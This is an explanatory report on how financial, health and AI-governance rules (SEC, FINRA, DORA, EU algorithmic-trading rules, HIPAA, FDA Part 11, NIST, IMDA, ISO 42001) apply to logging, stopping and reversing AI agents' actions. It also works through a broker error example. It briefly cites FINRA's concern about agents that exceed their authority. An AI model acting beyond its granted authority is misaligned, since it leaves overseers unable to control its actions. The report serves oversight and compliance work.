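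Here, "audit trail" means the history of a stored record, not of an agent's run. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) adds that the requirement covers only the final version of a required record. If an agent drafts three orders and sends the third, the firm must preserve the memorandum of the third but probably not the drafts. Neither rule mentions prompts or model outputs, but parts of a trace are still covered because a customer's message and the agent's reply are business communications.

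Rule 17a-4 requires firms to have a backup record-keeping system or some other form of redundancy, and to produce any stored record immediately when a regulator requests it. It doesn't require them to test restoring from the backup, so a firm that has never tried may discover during an examination that its backup can't be restored.

### What FINRA has told firms about agents

FINRA's annual oversight report first discussed the risks of AI agents in December 2025, including agents that exceed their authority and multi-step reasoning that is hard to trace, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA suggested that firms consider how to track and limit what agents do. For generative AI in general, it mentioned storing prompt and output logs and recording which model version the firm used and when. These suggestions cover much of what the SEC's rules leave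 out.

In January 2026, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert, published *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post listing six types of agent that firms were trying, including one that generates trading strategies and executes trades. The post created no new requirements and repeated the December risks, which Orrick (2026) summarised for clients.

FINRA's newest report, published on December 7, 2026, is more cautious. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), its suggested practices include keeping detailed activity logs, giving someone clear authority to shut an agent down, and denying agents access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. A firm that followed the suggestion about access could not use Ruppert's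 trade-execution agents. Firms can still let agents trade, since the suggestion isn't a ban, but they should expect examiners to ask them to justify it.

The guidance on agents in FINRA's 2026 report doesn't mention reversing an agent's actions. The law firm Snell & Wilmer goes further in *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI*, sensibly advising firms to make sure an AI system's automatic responses to security threats are "logged, supervised, and reversible".

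### Restoring data under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies to be able to withstand and recover from disruptions to their computer systems, as EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* explains.

Unlike the SEC's rules, DORA explicitly requires recovery tests. Under Article 12, which Better Regulation reproduces, a firm must document which data it backs up, how often, and how it will restore them. The minimum backup frequency depends on how critical or confidential the data are. The firm must test its backup and restoration procedures "periodically". Smaller firms under DORA's simplified regime must test at least once a year or upon every major change to their continuity plan, according to Advisera's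 *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*.

Under Article 12 of DORA, when a firm restores backups on its own systems, those systems must be "physically and logically segregated" from the source system. EIOPA's *DORA038*, an answer from the EU's insurance supervisor, quotes this requirement and notes that DORA doesn't define "source ICT system". A checkpoint folder on the agent's own machine would fit the requirement poorly under any definition. Article 12 was written for outages and lost data, so it probably doesn't cover every routine rollback in a sandbox, but it matters if the agent damages the database of customer accounts.

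Article 12 requires checks and reconciliations after recovery from an incident. For an agent that sends payments, this means comparing the restored database with the bank's records, because the restore may have erased entries for payments that were made. The article sets no general retention period for backups.

### Kill functions for trading algorithms

EU law treats trading as algorithmic when a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. An agent that makes these decisions therefore falls under rules written for much simpler programs. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue.

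To cancel orders selectively, the firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Most agent systems could record this by attaching the agent's name and run identifier to every order. The function only cancels unfilled orders and can't reverse a completed trade.

The full text adopted in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) also contains most of the runtime controls that agent developers have recently been rebuilding:

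- **Before an order goes out**, automatic limits must block prices, values and volumes outside set ranges. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. That would stop an agent stuck in a retry loop.
- **While the algorithm trades**, the trader in charge or an independent risk function must watch it in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event.
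- **After a trade**, the firm must compare its own logs with those of venues and brokers, in real time where they supply the information in real time.
- **When the software changes**, the firm must record what changed, when, who changed it and who approved it. A new model or prompt would probably count as a material change.

Each year the firm must also review and test its continuity arrangements, which include a policy for using the kill function and a plan for outstanding orders. It must run a stress test at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months, and the controls have to keep working throughout. EU investment firms must keep data on their orders and transactions for five years.

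The firm stays fully responsible to the regulator for software it buys, so it can't blame the vendor if the vendor's agent floods a market with orders.

### Patient records and drug trials

HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of health information, covers most healthcare providers and insurers, as well as companies that handle patient data for them, which can include an agent's vendor. Section 164.312 of the HIPAA Security Rule requires "audit controls", a way to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. The rule doesn't list the fields a log must contain, but it requires a unique identifier for each user. If an agent updates charts under a nurse's login, the log will attribute its changes to the nurse, so the agent should have its own account.

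Section 164.316 of the HIPAA Security Rule requires providers to keep their written policies for six years, along with records of any action or assessment that the rule requires them to document. Vendors often claim that HIPAA requires providers to keep all logs for that long, but it is less clear whether the requirement covers every line of an access log. A cautious provider would keep the logs that its reviews relied on for six years too.

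Providers must have a plan for backing up patient data and another for disaster recovery. Under the long-standing text of section 164.308, testing these plans is "addressable", which means a provider must test them if that is reasonable, or else document why it isn't and adopt a reasonable alternative. In January 2025 the US health department proposed to remove most of this flexibility and to require procedures for restoring critical systems within 72 hours. Regular restore drills would help a provider comply with either version.

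HIPAA also shows why undoing an action may not be enough. If an agent emails a test result to the wrong patient, the provider must presume a breach, even if the recipient deletes the message. Unless the provider can show that the data were probably not compromised, it must notify the affected patient within 60 days of discovering the breach.

When drug and device companies keep records required by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in electronic form, 21 CFR Part 11 requires a secure, time-stamped audit trail in which later changes don't hide earlier values. If an agent changes a laboratory value in a trial record from 4.1 to 1.4 and a rollback later restores 4.1, the trail must still show the original value, the wrong change and the correction.

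The company must keep this trail for at least as long as the underlying record, and other FDA rules set that period. An investigator in a drug trial, for example, generally keeps records for two years after the FDA approves the drug. Part 11 requires the company to validate its systems and keep records retrievable throughout the period, but it doesn't mention a restore test. It also requires each electronic signature to belong to one individual, so an agent can prepare a record for signing but can't sign it.

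In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing several of Part 11's own requirements, including the one on audit trails. The underlying record rules remained fully in force, so a company that can't explain a changed trial result can still face enforcement action.

### Frameworks written for AI

Unlike the rules above, the best-known AI frameworks are voluntary. A contract can make one binding between two companies, and an examiner may use one as a standard for good practice.

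The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, before most companies used agents. The framework recommends monitoring a system in production, assigning people responsibility for overriding or deactivating it, and planning for incidents and recovery, but it sets no retention period for records. In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents, including how far operators can already undo or roll back unwanted actions. The request creates no duties, but it shows that NIST considers reversal an open technical question. The following month the center launched an initiative on standards for agents.

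Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework treats the reversibility of an agent's actions as one factor in assessing risk. It recommends human approval before irreversible actions, monitoring after deployment, and a way to take a malfunctioning agent offline. Of these frameworks, it is the closest to the refund shop's problem. IMDA uses "checkpoint" to mean a point where a person must approve an action, not a saved state.

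ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how a company should manage its AI systems. Independent auditors can certify companies against it. Its controls include monitoring systems in operation and keeping event logs at least while a system is in use, but a company can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. The standard sets no fixed retention period and has no control specifically for reversing an agent's actions. A certificate shows that the company has a management process, but a buyer should ask separately for evidence that a particular agent can be stopped and its work restored.

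### A wrong order at a broker

Suppose a US broker lets an agent turn customers' messages into orders. On Monday, December 14, 2026, a customer asks for 100 shares of a company, and the agent orders 1,000:

1. At 10:02 the harness checks the order against a limit of $50,000. The order is worth about $20,000, so it passes.
2. The exchange fills the order at $20.00 a share.
3. At 10:09 a program compares the trade with the customer's message and raises an alert. An employee cuts off the agent's access. No unfilled orders are left, so a kill function would have nothing to cancel.
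4. The firm moves the 900 extra shares to its own error account and sells them at $19.90. It loses 900 × $0.10 = $90.
5. The customer keeps 100 shares at $20.00 and pays nothing for the mistake.

By 10:15 the customer's account is correct. The sale was compensation and not a rollback, so the market saw two real trades with real buyers and sellers. An examiner could ask for these records:

| Record | What it shows | How long the firm must keep it |
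|---|---|---|
| The customer's message and the agent's reply | The customer asked for 100 shares | 3 years |
| Memorandum of the first order | The agent ordered 1,000; the times, the price and the responsible employee | 3 years |
| Memorandum of the sale of 900 shares | How and when the firm corrected the error | 3 years |
| Trade confirmations | What the firm told the customer | 3 years |
| Blotter | Both trades | 6 years |
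| Ledgers for the customer and the firm | Where the 900 shares and the $90 went | 6 years |
| Supervisory procedures | Who could stop the agent, and what checks the firm had promised | 3 years after the firm replaces them |
| The agent's trace, model and prompt version, and the alert | Why 100 became 1,000, and who responded | No explicit period in the SEC's two rules |

The last row contains the information an examiner would most want, but it has the weakest legal protection. If the firm's tracing tool deletes everything after 30 days, the trace will be gone by mid-January. An examiner who arrives in 2028 will find a well-documented order for 1,000 shares and no explanation for it. The firm should keep the trace at least as long as the order memorandum.

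These duties still apply after the reversal. The blotter has to list all purchases and sales, so a single entry for 100 shares would be false. Even if the firm had caught the order before the exchange filled it, the memorandum would have had to show the order and its cancellation.

The most dangerous mistake would be for an engineer to restore the order database to its state at 10:01, which would correct the balances but delete the record of the error. If the firm uses the audit-trail option, its system must log that deletion and be able to re-create the original record. If it uses unerasable storage, the original must stay where it is. Either way, the firm should correct its books with new entries and keep required records where no rollback can change them.

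The firm's reporting duties also continue. US brokers report order events, including cancellations and executions, to a central database called the consolidated audit trail, normally by the next morning, so both trades belong there. A written complaint from the customer would go into the firm's quarterly statistics for FINRA. If the firm concluded that a significant failure of supervision had broken the rules, it would have to tell FINRA within 30 days. A single $90 error probably wouldn't require that notice, but the same fault in 5,000 orders might, even if the firm reversed every one.

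### Rules and the controls that supply the evidence

A company subject to several of these rules can meet much of the demand for evidence with the same few controls:

| Rule | Required evidence | Control that supplies it | Must the company test recovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | Orders, trades and communications, with originals preserved | Harness records linked to each order; storage that rollbacks can't change | No, but it needs a backup or other redundancy |
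| FINRA guidance (not binding in itself) | Activity logs, model versions and shutdown authority | Traces and a named person who can stop the agent | No |
| DORA, Article 12 | Backup policy, restoration procedures and test results | Checkpoints in a separate account; restore drills | Yes, periodically |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading | The source of every order, alerts, software changes and reconciled logs | Run identifiers, limits before each order, live monitoring and a kill function | Yes, every year |
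| HIPAA Security Rule | Activity in systems with patient data, and reviews of it | A separate account for the agent; access logs that staff examine | If reasonable, under the long-standing text |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Every change with its time and the earlier value; signatures by individuals | Saved old values, an append-only log and human sign-off | Not explicitly |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary) | Monitoring, deactivation and recovery plans | Monitors, a tested stop function and a rollback procedure | No fixed test |
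| Singapore's agentic AI framework (voluntary) | Approval of irreversible actions, and monitoring | Staging, an approval queue and alerts | No fixed test |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary) | Event logs while the system is in use, and a documented management process | Traces with a set retention period | No fixed test |
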